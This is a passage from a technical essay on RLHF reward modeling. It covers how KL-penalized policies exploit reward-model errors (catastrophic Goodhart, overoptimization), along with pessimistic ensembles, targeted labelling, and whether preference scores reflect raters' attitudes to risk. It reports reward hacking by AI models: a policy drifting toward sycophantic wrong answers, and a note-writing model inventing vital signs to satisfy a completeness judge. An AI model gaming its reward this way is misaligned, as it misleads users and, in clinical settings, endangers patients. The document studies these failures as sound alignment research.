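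This can make the policy prefer worse answers. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are the safe fix, which has an exact score, and the other half are many different redesigns, each with a true win probability of 75%. With exact scores, the policy at β = 0.5 would favour the safe fix by 3.6 to 1. If each redesign's score has an independent normal error with s = 1, the policy instead favours the redesigns by 2.1 to 1. Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean by s²/β, so the scores of the redesigns it writes are too high by 2 on average, which makes their win probability appear to be about 96%.

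The policy has many scores to choose from and picks those that errors have raised, much as it picked the excellent continuation of a risky opening. It does this even though nothing in the objective rewards uncertainty. Unlike a good continuation, an error that raises the score adds nothing for the user. The effect also depends on the errors being independent. If the reward model misjudges all redesigns by the same amount, that single error is as likely to raise their scores as to lower them.

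*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the same premium from control as inference, which conditions on success. If a reward model outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, conditioning on success gives the response an effective score of μ + s²/(2β). The paper describes this as the optimal Bayesian use of an uncertain score under that approach's assumptions. But the policy can't influence whether a score is right, just as it can't influence whether a software library works. The ordinary objective would use μ alone.

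This problem doesn't arise if each response's score is its expected true score given all the comparison data. Any policy based on those data then achieves, on average, the score it appears to achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this fact in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. For normally distributed true scores with variance v and independent errors with variance s², the expected true score is found by shrinking each estimate towards the mean, multiplying its distance from the mean by v/(v + s²). Underfitting and regularization also shrink scores, but not necessarily by the right amount.

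### When no best policy exists

The formula for the tilted policy divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states that Z must therefore be positive and finite. With Bradley–Terry scores, Z is the average of the odds raised to the power 1/β. This average can be infinite if a few responses have enormous odds.

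Suppose the probability that a reference response has odds above t is t^(−a) for t ≥ 1. This is a power law, and on the score scale it is an exponential distribution. Then

Z = a / (a − 1/β) if β > 1/a

and Z is infinite at any smaller β. With a = 2, one response in a hundred has odds above 10, and the limit is β = 0.5. The tilted policy's average score is 1 at β = 1, 3 at β = 0.6 and about 25 at β = 0.51. At 0.5 or below there is no best policy, as with exponentiated scores.

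Estimates become unreliable well before that limit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the χ² divergence to measure how well the reference policy covers the tilted one. This divergence is the squared ratio of the tilted policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged under the reference policy, minus one. For a power law, it is finite only if β is above 2/a. With a = 2 and β between 0.5 and 1, a best policy exists, but estimates based on reweighted reference samples have infinite variance, and a few samples with extreme scores dominate them.

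For a real language model with a length limit, Z is always finite, but training can still fail to get anywhere near the optimum. Suppose the power law with a = 2 is cut off at odds of a million. At β = 0.25, the tilted policy puts 75% of its probability on responses with odds above half a million. The reference policy produces such responses about three times in a trillion, so training would almost certainly never sample one.

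### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is even less effective when the scores themselves, not just the odds, have a heavy tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. By this definition, scores with an exponential tail are light-tailed, even though their odds follow a power law. For heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite at every β.

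They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an average score above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scores above it to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log( 1 / P_ref(r > t) )

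If the tail is t^(−3), then c = 10 and t = 1,000,000 give a KL divergence of about 0.0003. Such a policy differs from the reference policy in only one response in 100,000, but that response raises the average score by at least 10. With an exponential tail e^(−at), the divergence approaches a·c instead of zero as t grows. The penalty is then β·a·c and the gain is c, which is why no best policy exists once β falls below 1/a.

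The theorem extends to language models because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, and the score depends only on the finished text. It needs no assumption about how errors relate to quality. If true quality is light-tailed and errors make the scores heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous average score while its answers are no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them.

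For light-tailed errors, they prove a reassuring result. If error X and true quality V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the score is X + V, then average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. The reason is that the tilt splits into two factors:

exp( (X + V)/β ) = exp(X/β) · exp(V/β)

The policy therefore raises quality exactly as much as it would without errors at the same β, but it moves further from the reference policy. The result requires somewhat thinner tails than its wording suggests, because no optimum exists at small β when the tail is exponential.

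Even if errors average zero at every level of quality, selecting for high scores can stop improving quality when the errors aren't independent of it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only mediocre responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, have errors. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have a variance of 4. Nearly all responses with very high scores are then mediocre ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say average quality approaches 0 as the score cutoff rises, but the limit should be 1, because the best mediocre responses need the smallest errors to reach the cutoff. With either limit, raising the cutoff eventually stops improving quality. Tilting has the same problem. At β = 0.5, the policy gives mediocre responses 99.8% of its probability, and average quality is about 0.5, compared with 2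 if there were no errors.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

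This makes catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for these two models, but the evidence covers only the scores and not their errors, which the researchers expect to depend on quality. A sample of 16,000 texts also provides little evidence about responses that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts, and with a small β the trained policy can put most of its probability on those responses.

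Developers can replace the KL divergence with a penalty that grows faster when the policy makes a rare response much more common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study limits on the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α > 1. For order 2, it is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio under the reference policy. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses, the best policy is

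π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · max( r(y) − t, 0 )^(1/(α−1))

where the size of the limit determines the threshold t. For order 2, a response's weight grows in a straight line above the threshold, and an optimum exists whenever the scores have a finite variance.

This also makes the policy favour controlled gambles less strongly. With order 2 and a threshold of 0, it would favour opening with a redesign over the safe fix by 1.3 to 1, compared with 8.8 to 1 for the tilted policy at β = 1. Overrating the excellent redesign by 1 would increase its weight by 22%, whereas the tilted policy would multiply it by 2.7. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average score bounded for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, and they prove a similar result for best-of-n sampling. These guarantees apply to the reward model's scores, so they limit how much a policy can exploit errors but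 don't ensure that its answers improve.

### How much optimization the data can support

Overoptimization also occurs without heavy tails. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured true reward with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They found that as the KL divergence K grows, true reward first rises in proportion to √K and then declines. Kwa and colleagues suspect the decline comes from errors that depend on quality.

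Aouad and colleagues ask how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, true scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of all possible responses relevant. They prove that no method of using the comparisons can achieve an average gain above

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Increasing the KL divergence K stops helping once it exceeds roughly log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only about 2.3. If scores are normally distributed and every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would justify lowering β by less than a third.

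Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. They computed the tilted policy directly by weighting each answer by exp(r/β), so errors in policy training can't explain the results. They recorded the highest gold reward across the values of β they tried.

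For the smallest reward model, √(log M) fitted the peak gold reward under tilting with an R² of 0.991, compared with 0.795 for √M and 0.564 for M. Best-of-n selection gave almost the same figures. Returns to increasing M therefore diminish quickly, but the exact formula is less certain, because log M fitted nearly as well, at 0.988, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, √(log M) was clearly the better fit only for the two larger models.

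The experiment also provides limited evidence about small β because it used 8,192 answers per prompt. Lowering β far enough selects the top-scoring answer among them, so the results can't show what happens with rarer answers. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four prompts in detail and found distributions skewed towards low values, with no sign of a heavy upper tail.

### Pessimistic scores

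Developers can counteract the pull of uncertain scores by lowering them, which amounts to deliberate risk aversion. Hahami and colleagues derive such a reduction by imagining an adversary who can make the scores worse than the reward model believes, subject to a KL penalty. The effective score is then

−β · log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

where the average runs over the scores that the reward model considers possible. This is the earlier formula for risk-averse treatment of the environment, with β_env = −β. For normally distributed uncertainty, it equals μ − s²/(2β).

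Developers often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. Hahami and colleagues show that several common ways of combining their scores are special cases or approximations of this formula. Suppose eight of ten models give a redesign a score of 4.60 and two give it −0.85, while all ten give the safe fix 1.73.

| Rule | Redesign's score | Equivalent win probability |
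|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten scores | 3.51 | 97.1% |
| Pessimistic formula, β = 1 | 0.74 | 67.8% |
| Average minus variance/(2β), β = 1 | 0.87 | 70.6% |
| Pessimistic formula, β = 0.5 | −0.04 | 48.9% |
| Average minus variance/(2β), β = 0.5 | −1.76 | 14.7% |
| Lowest of the ten scores | −0.85 | 30.0% |

The redesign scores higher under the average, and the safe fix scores higher under every other rule. At β = 0.5, the variance rule gives a score below that of every model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues note that no belief based on these ten scores could justify a score that low.

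A pessimistic penalty of the right size can offset the policy's preference for uncertain responses without making it averse to them. Independent normal errors multiply a group's total weight by exp(s²/(2β²)), and subtracting s²/(2β) from each score divides it by the same factor. The policy then chooses between groups as if it knew their true scores, although within a group it still favours overrated responses.

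Lower quantiles usually don't cancel the inflation exactly. The 1% quantile of a normal distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, whatever β is. With s = 1, subtracting 2.33 overcorrects when β is above about 0.21 and undercorrects when it is below. But quantiles stay finite for heavy-tailed distributions, for which the pessimistic formula can break down.

All these methods depend on a good estimate of uncertainty. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%. Models trained on the same data may also share mistakes, which don't show up as disagreement between them. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They cite Thomas Coste and colleagues, who found that pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking, and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when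 the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

Pessimism can also apply to win probabilities. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) modify methods that train a policy to beat competing responses, replacing a response's average win probability with a risk measure that gives more weight to the opponents it does badly against. For example, a response that beats half its opponents 99% of the time and the other half 30% of the time averages 64.5%. If only the worse half counts, it scores 30% and ranks below a response that beats every opponent 60% of the time. Horwitz and colleagues report better results on safety without a statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

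Limiting extreme rewards can be a mistake when the true stakes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose true profits are heavy-tailed. If its developer clips the reward to a fixed range, all losses beyond that range get the same reward, so the agent can have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Labelling the answers that optimization will favour

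Instead of penalizing uncertainty, developers can collect labels where errors would do the most damage. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) consider a cheap judge that is accurate on almost everything the reference policy writes but overrates a few rare answers. Suppose 1% of answers are bad and the judge scores them 1 point above the good ones. The judge will look excellent on a random sample of answers. But at β = 0.25, tilting the policy toward the judge's scores multiplies the odds of a bad answer by about 55, so 36% of the tilted policy's answers are bad.

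One proposal is to draw the answers to be labelled from an "envelope" distribution. Each answer's probability under the envelope is proportional to the highest probability that any tilted policy would give it if the true scores were reasonably close to the judge's. This choice provably minimizes the worst-case ratio between an answer's probability under such a policy and its chance of being labelled. That ratio appears in a bound on how much the final policy loses by using an imperfect judge. The guarantee assumes that the judge is close enough to the truth, which developers usually can't check.

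One test offered a language model two answers to each of 58 trivia questions, the correct one and a wrong one that the user claimed to believe. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting at β = 0.25, computed exactly, raised this to 37.7%. Replacing the judge's scores with correct ones for 256 answers sampled from the original model left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were correct. Replacing the scores for 256 answers drawn from the envelope instead reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

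Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method by training a model. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored the notes for completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs, such as a blood pressure reading nobody had mentioned. The researchers had another model revise the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and then trained the note writer with DPO. The table shows the results after 128 updates, averaged over three runs.

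| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented most of the damage but improved quality by less than 0.01 over the untrained model. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the quality ratings and the labels, so physicians might judge the notes differently.

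A simpler option is to label answers from the policy optimized against the flawed judge, since many of these are also overrated. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that this isn't enough when the judge overrates several kinds of bad answer by different amounts. The optimized policy mostly writes the most overrated kind, so the labels can miss the other kinds, which the next round of training can then exploit.

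## Whether the scores express anyone's attitude to risk

Better labels make the scores predict raters' choices more accurately, but they don't justify using the distances between scores to decide which gambles to take. That justification has to come from a connection between how raters compare answers and what risks they would accept.

### Reliability, strength and risk

A score could measure how reliably a rater chooses one answer over another, how much better she thinks it is, or which gambles over answers she would accept. Ordinary comparisons record only how reliably she chooses.

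In expected utility theory, utility describes a person's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if these preferences meet four conditions, we can give every outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. She must be able to rank any two lotteries, and her rankings must be transitive. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it determines her choice. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not change which she prefers, a condition called independence.

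In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes this theorem as the result that RLHF relies on to justify a single numerical reward. He adds that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF, because raters' preferences change over time, depend on framing and can be intransitive. A more basic problem is that the theorem starts from choices between lotteries, which ordinary preference data do not contain.

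If the excellent redesign in the programming example has a utility of 1 and the failed one has a utility of 0, the utility of the safe fix is the chance of success at which the rater is indifferent between the safe fix and the redesign. This chance is 47% when calculated from log-odds and 80% when calculated from win probabilities. For these three outcomes, the scores express her attitude to risk only if she would switch at 47%.

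Her switching point doesn't show how much better she thinks one answer is than another. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, point out that the usual measures of risk attitude mix strength of preference with attitude to risk, and they propose comparing a person's utility function with her strength of preference. Suppose the rater considers the step from the failed redesign to the safe fix 1.5 times as large as the step from there to the excellent redesign. The three outcomes then lie at 0, 0.6 and 1 on her strength-of-preference scale. If she demands a 70% chance of success, rather than the neutral 60%, she is risk-averse relative to that scale. But she is risk-seeking relative to win probability, where a neutral person would demand 80%.

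Economists have debated for decades whether the utilities used in risky decisions should model risk attitude, strength of preference, both or neither (reviewed in Wakker 1994). Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, restate Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 argument that utility differences should not be read as strengths of preference, though they are easily mistaken for them. The inequality u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z) is just a rearrangement of u(w) + u(z) > u(y) + u(x), which means that a person prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. That choice doesn't show how strongly she prefers w to x.

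### Utilities from choice frequencies

Someone who wants to treat Bradley–Terry scores as utilities can argue from the noise. If random error blurs every comparison to the same extent, a larger difference in value always produces a more reliable choice, and equally reliable choices indicate equal differences. The economist Gerard Debreu worked out conditions for this in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. As Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates them, the main one is the quadruple condition. With P(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b, it requires that

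P(a, b) ≥ P(a′, b′) exactly when P(a, a′) ≥ P(b, b′)

The other condition requires enough variety among the options. If one option beats a second at least 70% of the time and a third at most 70% of the time, the first must beat some option exactly 70% of the time, and the same must hold for other percentages. Debreu proved that when both conditions hold, there is a utility function for which a larger difference in utility between two options means that the better one wins more often. The theorem assumes no particular link function.

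Pooled data can violate the quadruple condition. When raters disagreed about the redesign, they still chose the safe fix over the comparison response more often than they chose the redesign over it. The condition therefore requires them to choose the safe fix over the redesign at least half the time, but they did so only 49.2% of the time.

Even when the condition holds, the resulting utilities concern sure outcomes. Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959) treats chance in the options and chance in the choosing as separate situations, although it uses the same mathematics for both. To connect them, Ryan builds on a 2008 theorem by John Dagsvik, which adds a condition about lotteries. If people are at least as likely to choose a over b as a′ over b′, this must remain true when all four options are mixed in the same proportion with the same other outcome. Together with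 the remaining conditions, this makes the utility of a lottery the average utility of its outcomes.

The claim that scores are utilities for gambles can therefore be tested. If it is true and the link is logistic, raters who must choose between the safe fix and an even-chance redesign should pick the redesign about 53% of the time (σ(1.87 − 1.73) ≈ 0.53).

Some experiments with ordinary lotteries support the general idea. In one that Ryan describes, Schmidt and Neugebauer gave 24 people the same 28 choices on three consecutive days. Most violations of independence came from people who also changed their answers between days, which suggests expected utility plus noise. Other experiments are evidence against the idea, and any model of this kind also handles one simple case poorly. If a rater chooses between two versions of the redesign, one with a 51% chance of success and one with 50%, their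 average scores differ by 0.05, so the logistic model predicts that she takes the better one 51.4% of the time. Ryan notes that people rarely choose an option that is obviously worse in this way, and he calls the models' failure to account for this a major limitation.

The assumption of equal noise is also doubtful for sure outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin recount a counterexample by Leonard Savage, in which a boy chooses between a pony, an ordinary bicycle and a better bicycle. He wavers between the pony and either bicycle but never hesitates between the two bicycles. Suppose he picks the pony over the ordinary bicycle 52% of the time, and the better bicycle over the pony 52% of the time. Adding the log-odds gives the better bicycle a lead of 0.16 over the ordinary one, which predicts that he will pick it 54% of the time. If he actually picks it 98% of the time, the direct comparison gives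 a lead of 3.89, about 24 times as large.

The bicycles are easy to compare because they are alike. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) notes that models in Debreu's tradition ignore differences in how easily pairs can be compared, and develops a model that allows for them. Language model answers are probably also easier to compare when they are alike. Two versions of the small fix that differ by one obvious slip are easier to compare than a small fix and a redesign, so their scores may be far apart even if the slip hardly matters.

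Baccelli and Mongin also object to the interpretation itself. Models of random choice are meant for people who have no settled ranking or who make mistakes in acting on one. They argue that it would be strange to credit these people with a precise ranking of preference differences. I. J. Good's condition on odds, or Debreu's on probabilities, can make the scores consistent without making them measure strength of preference. Their objection seems right about what the scores mean, but it leaves open whether how reliably people choose an option happens to track strength of preference or risk preference well enough to be useful.

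### Tilting as conditioning

Another defence of the scores is that the policy has no attitude to risk. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the reference policy as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and the tilted policy as the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also treats the reward as a log-likelihood, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still relies on the equivalence for agents that act over many steps. On this reading, the policy's 90% probability of opening with a redesign is the result of inference and does not reflect a willingness to take risks.

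Korbak and colleagues propose more than a change of vocabulary, because they argue that RLHF succeeds by matching a target distribution. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring text, even if the scores are perfect and nobody wants a model that says only one thing. They also point to generative distributional control, which moves a model towards a target distribution without maximizing any reward and gets results comparable to KL-regularized training. They conclude that we should describe the target of RLHF as a distribution and not as a gambler's optimum.

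A developer still has to choose the evidence. Korbak and colleagues write that exponentiating the reward is the standard way to build the target, "but there are others", and that a developer can choose a target that doesn't capture the task. One alternative they mention is a filter that removes every text containing a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The table applies several kinds of evidence to the programming example, with a reference policy that uses both openings equally often and completes half its redesigns well.

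| What the policy conditions on | Redesign against safe fix |
|---|---|
| Success, with a probability proportional to the win odds | 8.8 to 1 |
| Winning one comparison with the comparison response | 1 to 1.32 |
| Winning ten independent comparisons in a row | 2.3 to 1 |
| Having a win probability above 50% | 1 to 2 |

Every row applies Bayes' rule correctly. The first row corresponds to Bradley–Terry scores at β = 1, and its "success" is an event invented to make the formula work. The second row is the log-sigmoid target, and the third is the same target at β = 0.1. Only these last two describe events that someone could observe by asking raters.

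If the score is a log-likelihood, β should be 1, because a Bayesian counts each piece of evidence once. Setting β to 0.1 has the same effect as counting the evidence ten times. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian perspective offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

A policy with a Bayesian origin can still be described as having a risk attitude, because expected utility theory describes which gambles an agent accepts, whatever produced its behaviour. When a software library determines the outcome, Levine's repair restores an average of scores. The spacing between scores then acts as a utility function again and has to be justified.

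### Asking how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should ask raters for the spacing between scores instead of inferring it. If the worse answer in one pair contains an obvious spelling mistake and the worse answer in another contains dangerous medical advice, raters would pick the better answer almost every time in both pairs. The Bradley–Terry model therefore treats the two improvements as equal. If both win rates are 99%, the better answer leads by 4.60 in each pair.

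Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only which answer won can always find the best model. The proof uses two models and two prompts, and each model gives the better answer to one prompt. Two people can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so a training method must select the same model for both people, and it will be the worse model for one of them. This theorem doesn't refute the argument from noise, because it assumes that labels always match the preferred answer. A defender of choice frequencies would want many noisy labels per pair. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets rarely contain them, and that the spelling example would remain a problem if they did.

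To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers to judge more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena. Labelers picked the better answer and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the worse one. Some labels used a reference improvement as the unit instead of money. The labelers said that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than choosing alone. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, then trained a model with a version of DPO that fits the better answer's lead in implicit reward to the scaled amount.

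On held-out pairs, this cardinal model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than ordinary DPO's. Some advantage was expected, because the cardinal model was trained to minimize this error and DPO was trained without the amounts. The result still shows that the amounts contain learnable information that single binary labels didn't supply.

Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the amounts are more peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails, and take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That inference seems mistaken. The model assumes logistic noise when raters compare one pair repeatedly. How amounts vary across thousands of different pairs depends on which pairs the researchers collected.

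In a better test, labelers chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Ordinary DPO and the cardinal version each used the labels for the individual prompts to predict that choice.

| Method | All 401 cases | 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal DPO | 90.27% correct | 91.67% correct |
| Ordinary DPO | 83.29% correct | 33.33% correct |

(The last column adds up to more than 100% because either prediction counts as correct when the labeler was indifferent.) These results are good evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs where counting wins gives the wrong answer. But ordinary DPO used only which answer won on each prompt, so the experiment did not compare stated amounts with carefully measured win rates.

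With full training on the collected data, the cardinal version and ordinary DPO favoured the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style.

Stated amounts measure strength of preference, though, and they must also predict risky choices if a policy is to average them. Whitfill and Slocum connect the two by assuming that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeler and that her preferences between models follow expected utility. The earlier rater with outcomes at 0, 0.6 and 1 might pay $6 to replace the failed redesign with the safe fix and $4 more to replace the safe fix with the excellent redesign. A policy trained on these amounts would accept an uncontrolled redesign with a 65% chance of success. She would refuse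 it because she requires a 70% chance.

Choosing between models comes closer to a choice under risk. Whitfill and Slocum treat prompts mathematically as states of the world, and a user who picks a model before knowing what she will ask it is choosing a gamble. But a labeler who sees all three prompts may think of each model as a bundle of answers that she gets in full, in which case her choice involves no risk.

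Strength of preference can also be measured without money. In 1955, Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet suggested asking a person who owns two appliances which one she would rather trade for a better one. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that such swaps, unlike lotteries and choice frequencies, can count both as real choices and as evidence of strength. A rater with a failed redesign and a safe fix could say whether she would rather upgrade the failed redesign to a safe fix or the safe fix to an excellent redesign. Her answer would show which upgrade she values more, but not which gambles she would take.

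### Choosing between an answer and a lottery

Offering raters the gamble would test their attitude to risk directly. A rater would see the failed redesign, the safe fix and the excellent redesign, then choose between the safe fix and a draw that gives her the excellent redesign with a stated chance and the failed one otherwise. The experimenter would vary the chance until she is indifferent. Alternatively, the experimenter could keep the chances equal and vary the quality of the sure answer until she is indifferent, which measures her certainty equivalent directly. The table lists what she would do if her utility matched each scale.

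| Her utility matches | She switches at a chance of | Sure answer worth as much as an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | 5% | 98.0% |
| Log-odds | 47% | 86.7% |
| Probit score | 55% | 81.6% |
| Win probability | 80% | 64.5% |
| Log of win probability | 87% | 54.5% |

The rater has to choose before the draw. If the experimenter makes the draw first and shows her the resulting program next to the safe fix, she compares two sure outcomes again. With the logistic win rates from the example, she would pick the redesign 50.8% of the time, whatever her attitude to risk. She should also have to use the program she ends up with, because a failed redesign has no consequences for someone who only labels it.

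One match at 47% could be a coincidence, so the test should be repeated with other sets of outcomes, especially near the top of the scale. For example, a rater could choose between a sure answer with a 99% win probability and a lottery between answers with 99.9% and 90%. Someone with log-odds utility would accept the lottery if the chance of the better answer were at least 51%, while someone neutral in win probability would need at least 91%. The scores should come from the same rater's repeated comparisons, since pooled scores also reflect disagreement between people.

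Earlier attempts to measure utility with lotteries faced practical difficulties. Baccelli and Mongin describe a 1957 experiment in which Donald Davidson, Suppes and Sidney Siegel needed an event that people treated as an even chance, but their subjects favoured either heads or tails, and either odd or even numbers. The researchers finally used a die marked with two nonsense syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ. The results didn't settle whether people maximize expected utility.

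Davidson and Suppes also worried that people enjoy or dislike gambling itself, which would distort any choice between a sure thing and a lottery. To check for this, a developer can then offer the rater an even chance of the safe fix or the failed redesign, and ask what chance of the excellent redesign, with failure otherwise, would be just as good. Under expected utility, the answer is half her original switching point, or 35% for the rater who demanded 70%. If her answers don't follow this pattern, no set of scores can represent her attitude to risk, and changing the link or transforming the score won't help. If they do, the developer could keep the comparisons for ranking answers and use the lottery choices to set the distances between them.

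Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying lottery choices in future work. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a closely related test with language models as the subjects. The researchers asked models to choose between outcomes and fitted Thurstonian utilities, which assume normal noise. They then derived the utility of a lottery from the models' choices and compared it with the average utility of its outcomes. Larger models came closer to expected utility, both in lotteries with stated probabilities and in scenarios whose probabilities the model had to infer.

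The argument from choice frequencies needs this comparison, and for large models the result counts in its favour. But a good match on average can't show that the scale is right among outcomes that win at least 99% of the time, where the link functions diverge. The result also covers only the choices that models make when asked. These may differ from the gambles the models take while writing code, and from the gambles that the people who rated their answers would accept.
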